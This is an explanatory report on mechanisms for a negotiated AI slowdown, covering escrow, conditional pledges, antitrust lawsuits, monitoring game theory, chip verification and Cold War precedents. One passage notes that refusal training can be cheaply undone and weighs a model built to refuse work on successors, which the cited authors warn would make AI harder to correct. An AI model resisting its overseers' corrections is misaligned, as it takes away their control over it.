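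A deposit large enough to restrain a state with a decisive advantage may be far more than any legislature would hand over today. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing something that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

Finally, a state powerful enough to overpower its rivals might also be able to take its asset back from the holder. The holder could reduce this danger by destroying the asset at the first sign of an attack, so that the state would have to strike the holder and its rivals at the same time.

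Developers could use escrow for a slowdown more easily than states could, because a bank or court can hold a company's money without fearing an invasion. But the power shift problem remains, because losing a year's revenue will not deter a company that expects to control most of a vastly larger economy after a successful breakout.

### Giving up the means

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an act that makes breaking a promise very difficult or impossible. Such a guarantee would not depend on the size of any penalty or on who later held office. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that can't design certain weapons, or that refuse to design them even when their operators order them to.

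Developers don't yet know how to build either kind reliably. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers meant to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Leaving out dangerous abilities is also hard, because they may emerge as a system becomes more generally capable. A system with no information about weapons might still make a scientific discovery that others turn into a weapon.

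The guarantee would also have to cover later systems, because a model that refuses to help attack other countries might still help build a successor without that limit. A model could in principle refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this would mean deliberately making AI systems harder to correct, and that the same technique could lock in a badly chosen or malicious principle. Rivals would also need to confirm that no unrestricted system existed elsewhere.

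Hardware might enforce some limits more reliably than training does. Engineers have proposed mechanisms on AI chips that would restrict what the chips can be used for, but they say the technology could take several years to develop.

Two of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas concern weapons and other military assets. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attack, so its owner can't use it to strike first. The owner would have reason to deceive it by faking an attack, and the enemy by hiding one. A weapon that can't operate outside certain borders is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. "Automatic degradation" would lock or destroy some of a state's own assets, such as the power supply to its military data centers, once sensors detected that it had struck first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a party complained of serious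 violations, United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

A developer that wants to stop racing can delete a half-trained model so that it can't resume the training run from a saved copy. It could still start again with the same chips and staff, so deletion delays its return to the race but doesn't prevent it. That delay may be enough for a pause of a few months, because rivals would have time to respond while the developer repeated the work.

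### "We stop if you stop"

A conditional pledge takes effect only when others make the same pledge. An assurance contract applies this idea to a group and binds its signers only once enough of them have joined. Crowdfunding often works this way, with backers paying only if a project reaches its target.

A pledge to hold back only if the rival also signs removes the danger of moving first. In RAND's example with a shared cost of 30, a country that holds back alone gets 6, compared with 30 if both race and 60 if both hold back. As long as signers keep their word, a country that signs gets 60 if its rival signs too and 30 if it does not, but never 6. If the shared cost is only 10, each signer would gain 14 by cheating, so the pledge also needs a penalty larger than 14.

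A developer gives up nothing under the pledge until the others join, so signing it may reveal very little. A developer that is sure one rival will never sign can promise to stop, be praised for it and keep racing. If a developer sees a 2% chance that every rival will join, and would lose 50 by honoring the pledge, its expected loss from signing is only 1. A developer that plans to cheat after the others stop has even more reason to sign. Refusing to sign may be better evidence, since a developer that would gladly stop along with everyone else loses nothing by signing, unless it doubts that the others would comply.

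The threshold for joining therefore matters a great deal. If seven developers each have an independent 80% chance of signing, all seven will sign only 21% of the time, but at least five will sign 85% of the time. A threshold of five makes signing more informative, because the signers are more likely to have to stop. It also leaves them exposed to up to two developers who keep going.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in 2026, would apply this mechanism to employees instead of companies. Each signer would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every leading lab signed the same statement. Signers could take leave, walk out, or keep working but only on safety projects. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal does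 not fix *N* or *K*, and suggests a survey to find out what researchers would accept. Its author can't currently lead the project.

A secure website would verify each signer's employment but keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. Until then, it would publish how many people had signed at each lab, without naming the lab. The idea came partly from biologists who voluntarily halted work on "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

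Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs. Those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and employees in China might face consequences beyond dismissal. The author has not fully solved the problem of checking a work email address without any risk of alerting the employer.

Since every lab must reach *N*, too few signatures at one Chinese company would prevent the walkout everywhere. Researchers who expected this could sign at little risk, so the public count would be weaker evidence of what they are willing to sacrifice. Dropping the Chinese labs would make a walkout more likely, but American researchers might then refuse to join. Leaving out slower American labs would cause a similar problem. A commenter on the post estimated that companies such as Meta and xAI were two to five months behind the leader, so a year's pause would need their staff too.

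### Punishing only those who promised

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) combines a conditional pledge with sanctions. In the model, pairs of developers race through a series of steps toward a large prize. Safe development costs more and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe development is faster, at speed *s*. With probability *p*_r, a disaster wipes out everything an unsafe developer has gained.

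When the prize is large, two developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe, as long as *p*_r is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one, so when developers copy whichever strategy earns more, safety prevails without help only if *p*_r is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p*_r is between these thresholds, developers tend toward unsafe development even though they would be better off if all were safe.

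Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers agree in advance to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that breaks it loses speed as a penalty, but one that never signed isn't punished. In the lower part of the range between the two thresholds, the most successful strategy is to commit, develop safely with a partner that has also committed, and punish that partner if it cheats. Without a committed partner, a developer following this strategy develops unsafely, so rivals that refuse to sign can't exploit it.

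How well a sanction works depends on its strength and on how much it slows the developer imposing it. In the main simulations, a sanction cuts a cheater's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of safe development. If punishing slows the other developer by only 0.3, unsafe development becomes less common. If punishing slows it by 1, it loses all its speed, and some cheaters survive. Han and colleagues get similar results when an outside institution imposes the sanctions.

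They favor voluntary commitments because penalizing all unsafe development would also discourage it when the risk is low and developers as a group benefit from speed. But in their model a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so a 30% chance of disaster counts as low. If disasters also harmed outsiders, much less unsafe development would be worthwhile, and the lack of penalties for non-signers would be a serious gap. The model also assumes that developers can see when a partner has cheated.

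### Courts, statutes and licenses

Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce agreements not to race. Powell notes that two companies in a contract dispute can save money by accepting binding arbitration, but only if the loser can't ignore the decision, and states lack that kind of enforcement. Companies in one country can sign a contract that sets damages for breaking a slowdown, and a court can order the violator to pay. A legislature can go further by making a license for large training runs depend on compliance. A licensing requirement also binds developers that never agreed to slow down, and the government can withdraw a license before a breakout succeeds. A company's own safety policy offers much less assurance because the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause.

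No court has the same authority over two rival states, but a state can make its promises harder to break by changing its own laws. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require consultation before the president uses force, which would make a surprise attack politically harder to launch. The law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week, so an attack carried out by AI systems in a few hours might not qualify. A later Congress could also repeal the requirement.

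### When an agreement to slow down looks like a cartel

Antitrust law could limit the companies' advantage in making binding commitments. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A contract to develop AI more slowly could count as an agreement to limit output or innovation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A separate statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection. If a court found a slowdown contract illegal, it would be unlikely to enforce the penalties that made the contract credible.

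The question became urgent after Amodei published an essay on September 12, 2026, calling for the industry to pace its development. He wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between the labs, CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money.

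According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company deciding by itself to do so. As evidence of an agreement, they cite Amodei's essay and the supportive public replies that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis gave the same day. A public signal meant to start negotiations succeeds if rivals respond in kind, but their response may also help a plaintiff argue that they made a deal.

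Lawyers disagree about whether such a deal would be illegal. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs hurt their case by talking about slowing down, because antitrust economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output. He says they could have emphasized joint safety procedures and presented slower releases as a result. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects such agreements. Under this doctrine, courts may allow a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project.

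Useful cooperation between companies can become a violation. Clubic reports that carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. The carmakers had agreed to limit a public benefit. AI developers would say they were limiting a danger, but a court would still have to decide how much of the slowdown served safety and how much served profits.

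American enforcers have encouraged cooperation on safety while resisting a special antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He worried that established companies would use the rules to keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised a similar objection.

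Stanley Woodward, then heading the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any leading lab with a concern could get a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department can also review a proposed collaboration in advance. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. But that statement doesn't clearly cover the agreements a slowdown requires, on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Official reassurance also wouldn't stop customers from suing.

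The companies gave different accounts of whether they needed an exemption. Altman said that OpenAI could begin work on safety without waiting for an exemption or new legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Both positions can be correct, because sharing test results is much easier to defend than agreeing on how fast to build.

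In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking legal commentators in November whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Until a court or legislature settles the question, a developer takes the least antitrust risk by halting alone, without a contract obliging rivals to follow. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

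## What monitoring does a negotiated pause need?

A costly signal may persuade a rival to negotiate. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that this willingness has to come first, because there is little point in working out how to enforce a deal that neither side is open to making. But once two rivals have agreed to a pause, it lasts only if neither would gain from a breakout, a secret or sudden return to racing while the other still holds back. The compliant side's response window is the time it has to detect and answer a breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. The forum post *AI Breakout Time* proposes designing an AI pause around how long a cheater would need to break out, citing the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a precedent.

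### Enough to deter, but not too much to pay for

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much monitoring such a deal needs and how much it can afford. In the model, a leading country proposes a level of monitoring to a country that is behind it. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each decides whether to pause or secretly advance. Before monitoring costs, each country's payoffs are:

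| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These figures combine the value of surviving, which Gan sets at 1, with the value of strategic control, which he sets at 4. The countries split control evenly unless one advances while the other pauses, in which case the one that advances takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and advancing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

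Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that catches its rival in time will restart its own program, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *q* is the probability of catching a breakout within the response window, cheating doesn't pay when

1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *q* must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

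Gan assumes that monitors detect a breakout at random, at a rate of *m* per month, so the probability of catching it within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). For that probability to reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 a month, so monitors who needed 31 months on average to discover a breakout would be good enough.

The second limit is what the countries are willing to pay. Each gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating, and monitoring costs each of them 27*m*. Neither will accept a deal if *m* is above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month, which corresponds to an average detection time of 18 months. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions:

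0.383/*w* ≤ *m* ≤ 0.056.

The two limits meet when the window is 6.9 months. With a shorter window, monitoring strong enough to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter only a rival that has the payoffs in the table and calculates correctly. A rival that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost them 5.2 each, more than three times what they gain from the deal.

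Monitoring also doesn't guarantee cooperation. It turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, and Gan notes that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries accept inspection. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters, a country has to be certain that its rival will comply before it is willing to comply itself. If the countries paid for monitoring that detected a breakout in 24 months on average instead of 31, 59% confidence would be enough. A costly signal sent before the talks could provide some of that confidence.

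### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from picking up the leader's advances, and it has less to pick up as the gap closes.

A pause stops both countries from improving their AI, but they keep adding chips and data centers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research. So a follower that cheats in the second year starts from the same technology as one that cheats on the first day, but advances faster. The leader then has less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

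| Month of the pause | Follower's time to catch up (months) | Slowest average detection that deters (months) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 neither country would pay for the monitoring, even though it would still work. The deal holds until month 18.9. By comparison, Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed pause by the United States and China, would last five years.

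A fixed standard for how quickly inspectors must detect a breakout would also fail over time. Monitors who took ten months to find one would be quick enough if it began on the first day, but if it began in month 12, they would find it after the follower had overtaken the leader.

### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
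| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.4 months is enough, and the deal holds until month 31.8. The model stops applying then, because a follower that cheated any later wouldn't catch up before Gan's pause ended on schedule at 36 months and the leader restarted. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, longer than the 12 they have at the start.

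Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the chance of catastrophe falls by 32% if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying the same reduction to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. The pause is then worth 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more to prevent it. Inspectors would have to verify the safety research too, but the deal would still last longer than in the main example if this added less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

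A pause is hardest to sustain between closely matched rivals. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries were also equal in capability, any secret progress would put the cheater ahead, and the deal would depend on how large a lead had to be to be decisive. If six months were enough, no deal could start, but if it took 12 months, the deal would hold until month 12.4.

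These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and took the speed of AI progress and the follower's lag from a scenario. The results are also sensitive to the assumed risk that a race ends in catastrophe, which is 40% in the game but 80% in the scenario. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join a race that would probably destroy both, so its threat to restart isn't credible until after six months of safety research. The deal then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk were 28%, the deal would be worth less to both sides and would last only until month 0.1.

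The model also assumes that the paused leader loses decisively if the follower overtakes it. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. Such a breakout would be worth attempting only if a temporary lead were useful in itself. Finally, Gan assumes that monitors never raise false alarms and that monitoring costs only money.

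### What inspectors might see

Inspection can also reveal a country's secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. A deal has to give a rival enough access to detect cheating, but the same access may show the rival how to attack or outbuild the country being inspected. If the monitoring needed to prove compliance reveals too much, that country can't trust its rival not to exploit what it learns, and no deal is possible.

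In Coe and Vaynman's model, the budget for inspectors is negligible compared with the cost of arming. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond, because they could make monitoring perfect and neither would then be worse off than without a deal. Gan reaches a bleaker result for short windows because better detection is expensive in that model. A country could also face both the expense of monitoring and the loss of secrets. At the start of Gan's pause, each country is 0.64 better off than in a race after paying for monitoring, so it would refuse inspections that exposed secrets worth more than that. By month 18, the margin falls to 0.04.

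Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Aircraft limits would have required inspections, because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Britain resisted these inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

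Better technology later eased the problem. Coe and Vaynman credit surveillance satellites with making the first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union possible, after similar talks in 1964 had failed. But satellites couldn't reliably track the mobile missiles covered by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile plant that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

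The largest AI data centers are hard to hide, like battleships, but their chips have more than one use, like aircraft. The same chips can serve customers or train a new model. Inspectors checking which they were doing might learn how the leader trains its models. If they passed this on to the follower, it would catch up sooner. The inspections would then let the follower see more of what the leader was doing, but give the leader less time to respond.

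*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and read their messages, code and computing records. The paper argues that these companies have few secrets left to protect, because employees change jobs and publish research, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or hack networks. Inspectors would need little new technology, since many companies already log experiments and record employees' screens.

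This argument is stronger for commercial secrets than for military ones. A government that accepts some leakage from a company may still refuse to let a rival's inspectors into a data center that runs intelligence or weapons programs. Leakage also makes a breakout by the leader less rewarding, because the leader's advances would soon reach the follower, but it helps a cheating follower catch up.

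### Finding the chips

Most proposals for verifying a pause track chips, because training an advanced model takes so many of them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals. They expect that inspectors could control the chips in declared data centers and follow new ones from the factory. They are much less confident about finding chips that a country already has and chooses to hide.

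The research organization Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the data centers for only 15% of the total, but it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

Cooling equipment is the best sign of a data center in overhead images. A site with about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 needs only the kind of cooling equipment found on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. One researcher's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four smaller ones. This is a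 single study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a country that tried to conceal its chips might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 of them.

Such a cluster could be large enough to matter. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. As training methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes fewer chips, and Barnett cites estimates of improvement from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, which is close to the limit of reliable satellite detection. At the fastest rate, it would take fewer than 2,000 after one year. Long pauses would therefore require limits on research as well as on chips.

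Research is harder to inspect than a data center. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, which may be feasible because few people can advance the frontier. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a country could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in a larger, monitored one. If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviewing people will reveal much less.

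Verification also becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte. An owner who deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copy remained. Barnett therefore recommends preventing the training of such models rather than relying on controlling their use afterward.

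### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors inside a declared data center can count the chips, watch them with tamper-proof cameras and measure the power and network traffic they use. They still have to distinguish permitted work, such as answering customers' questions, from forbidden training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one method, in which the operator declares what its chips did and inspectors repeat part of the work to see whether the results match. An agreement could exempt small clusters, but developers are learning to train models across many small clusters at once, so they could use the exemption to evade the limits.

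Chips could eventually do some of the reporting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses hardware that would report how much computing a job used while protecting private information. Like the sensor at the missile plant, such a device could prove compliance without exposing much else. Enforcement by the chip itself remains largely a policy proposal, according to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). Choussat and Khoja acknowledge that a government could try to falsify these reports by extracting a device's secret keys or altering its data with a laser, which is one reason they prefer human inspectors.

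A draft treaty published in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes a simpler approach when these methods fall short. Inspectors would monitor declared clusters continuously. If they couldn't rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch off the chips, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The draft notes that American slaughterhouses already need a government inspector on site to operate.

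Switching off chips is easy to verify but gives up all the income from running existing models. In Gan's terms, it makes monitoring easier and cooperation less valuable. Barnett treats it as a last resort for rivals that don't trust anything more sophisticated.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that a pause fails because nobody can verify frontier capability. Inspectors probably can't measure everything a rival's AI can do. But most of these proposals would have them verify something more tangible: how many chips a country has and whether it is using them for large training runs.

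### A pause built into chip production

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint in 2026, propose a "hardwired pause". Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run approved ones. Some of the new chips would have a particular model's weights built into their circuits. As the older chips were phased out, countries would keep the economic benefits of AI but lose the means to resume the race. Researchers could still use training chips at internationally supervised sites.

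The proposal takes advantage of a supply chain with very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Koopmanschap and Barten add that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors and that only three firms make the fast memory they need. A secret factory for such chips is currently implausible.

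In Gan's model, halting the growth of training power would stop the response window from shrinking. That may be why the Berkeley authors can suggest a pause of a decade or more, while the pause in Gan's main example lasts 19 months, although their estimate depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They acknowledge that the plan requires a thorough census of existing chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the weakest part of verification. Developers of the approved models could also become monopolists, and chips that can only run models might still speed up research if one of those models were good at it.

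### When admitting inspectors is a costly signal

A country that accepts inspection exposes some of its secrets. Whether rivals learn anything from its acceptance depends on how much a country that meant to cheat would lose by accepting. In the earlier example of a proposed slowdown, a reliable developer gains 30 from the deal, while an opportunist gains 10 by keeping it and 50 by breaking it. Suppose now that the other side will agree only if there are inspections, which expose secrets, and that the race resumes if inspectors catch a cheat. A developer that refuses inspection gains 0.

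| Value of exposed secrets | Reliable type complies | Opportunist complies | Opportunist cheats, 85% chance of detection | Opportunist cheats, 20% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 35 |
| 15 | 15 | −5 | −7.5 | 25 |
| 35 | −5 | −25 | −27.5 | 5 |

When secrets are worth 15, only the reliable type lets good inspectors in, so admitting them is a credible signal. When secrets are worth 5, the opportunist lets them in too, but then complies because it would probably be caught cheating, so inspection works like a large enough bond. Weak inspection is dangerous because the opportunist always admits inspectors who catch only one cheat in five, and if the secrets are worth 35, it is the only type that does.

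The bottom row also shows why refusing inspection can be misleading. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. According to Coe and Vaynman, the office responsible for hiding those programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence had used earlier inspection teams to contact people plotting against him. Full inspection might have led to his death whether or not he had weapons. Senior American officials overlooked this and took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding something.

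A neutral inspector who reported only whether a country was complying would reduce the value of the exposed secrets. Admitting the inspector would therefore be a weaker signal, but a deal would be easier to reach, provided both sides trusted the inspector to be competent and discreet.

An offer to accept inspectors proves less than admitting them. Choussat and Khoja suggest that the United States could slow down at home and offer China a reciprocal audit, which they think China would have strong reasons to accept. But a government that expects a refusal can make such an offer without giving anything up, and the United States once proposed missile inspections that it was not prepared to undergo. Opening some sites before the rival has agreed to anything would be more convincing, if those are places where a cheat might hide its chips. An opportunist with a secret cluster can safely show inspectors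 its commercial data centers, but would find it much harder to let them choose which sites to visit, especially if they could choose military bases.

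## What happened when rivals signalled restraint at a cost in the past?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes gave up weapons or military options before the other side had agreed to anything. Three such concessions had very different results. When the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, the United States kept testing throughout the halt. NATO responded to Soviet troop cuts with proposals of its own, and a treaty followed. After the United States renounced biological weapons, the Soviet Union signed a ban on them and secretly built the largest known program to make them.

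### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985–1987

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union for four months, announced that the country would stop all its nuclear explosions starting on August 6, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt was to last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. Gorbachev extended it several times, although the United States never joined. Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, after more than 18 months.

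The halt kept Soviet weapons designers from testing new warheads while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. But the existing arsenal still worked, the test sites stayed open, and Gorbachev could resume testing whenever he liked. American officials also pointed out that the Soviet Union had completed a busy series of tests just before the halt.

Foreign governments could check the halt from a distance, because seismometers pick up all but the smallest underground explosions. In July 1986 Soviet authorities also let scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up instruments near the main test site in Kazakhstan.

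The Reagan administration refused to join. It said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, and that it couldn't verify a complete ban. Officials also remembered an earlier moratorium, which the Soviet Union had ended in 1961 with a large series of explosions. The House of Representatives was more receptive, but it could not make the decision alone. In August 1986 it voted to stop paying for all but the smallest tests for a year if the Soviet Union also held back, but it dropped the measure before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik that October.

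Washington's wish to keep testing explains the outcome better than doubt about whether the Soviet Union had stopped. Events in 1991 and 1992 support this reading. Gorbachev declared another moratorium in October 1991, France suspended its tests the following April, and Congress imposed an American moratorium that autumn. The Soviet concession was much the same as in 1985, but by 1992 the Cold War was over and the United States had far less use for new warheads.

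### Gorbachev's troop cuts, 1988

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, roughly a tenth of the total, within two years. It would withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. It would also cut 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from its forces in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union.

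NATO feared these forces most, because a surprise attack on Western Europe would have depended on them. They also helped keep the communist governments of Eastern Europe in power. A Soviet leadership that planned to attack or intimidate its neighbors would have lost much more by this cut than one that did not, which is why Kydd treats it as a leading example of successful reassurance.

NATO could follow the withdrawal by satellite, and journalists watched the first tanks leave Hungary in April 1989. The new American president, George H. W. Bush, nevertheless began with a policy review that lasted months. In May he proposed that each superpower keep no more than 275,000 troops in Europe outside its own territory, which would have required the Soviet Union to remove about 325,000 and the United States about 30,000. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that set equal limits on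 tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons and allowed inspections.

Economic weakness is the main rival explanation. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that decline left Soviet leaders with little choice but to retreat. If so, even an aggressive leadership might have needed to make the cuts to save money, and they revealed less about Gorbachev's aims than Kydd supposes. The speech was also one of several concessions. Gorbachev had already signed the 1987 missile treaty and begun to withdraw from Afghanistan, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Western leaders could consider all of these concessions when they signed the later treaty.

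### The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defenses such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended this to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army then destroyed its stocks and handed over part of its main research center, Fort Detrick, for work on cancer.

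The United States gave up little it valued. Its commanders doubted biological weapons would be useful in battle, and it could still threaten a nuclear response to a biological attack. It also had a selfish reason to discourage these weapons, since they might have given poorer countries a cheap way to threaten a superpower.

Outsiders could see the destruction of the stocks, but couldn't rule out that secret work continued elsewhere. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet program before he emigrated, later wrote that he and his colleagues had thought the American announcement was a sham.

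The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate biological treaty, which opened for signature the next year. Nixon's decision made agreement easier, though Britain had proposed such a treaty before he announced it. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories for its biological weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the program in 1992.

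### What separated success from failure

| | Test halt, 1985 | Troop cuts, 1988 | Biological weapons, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the concession expose the sender? | Slightly, and it could resume | Yes, by weakening its hold on Eastern Europe | Very little |
| Could the rival check it? | Yes, except for very small tests | Yes | It could see stocks destroyed, but not rule out secret work |
| Did the rival want a deal? | No | Yes, increasingly | It wanted the treaty and the weapons |

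Three cases can't show how much each factor contributed, especially since the successful one had all of them. They do show that verification is not enough when the rival would rather keep racing, and that a signed treaty can be a poor measure of success. Nixon got a treaty but not Soviet restraint, and Western governments didn't learn the extent of the Soviet program until defectors began to describe it in 1989.

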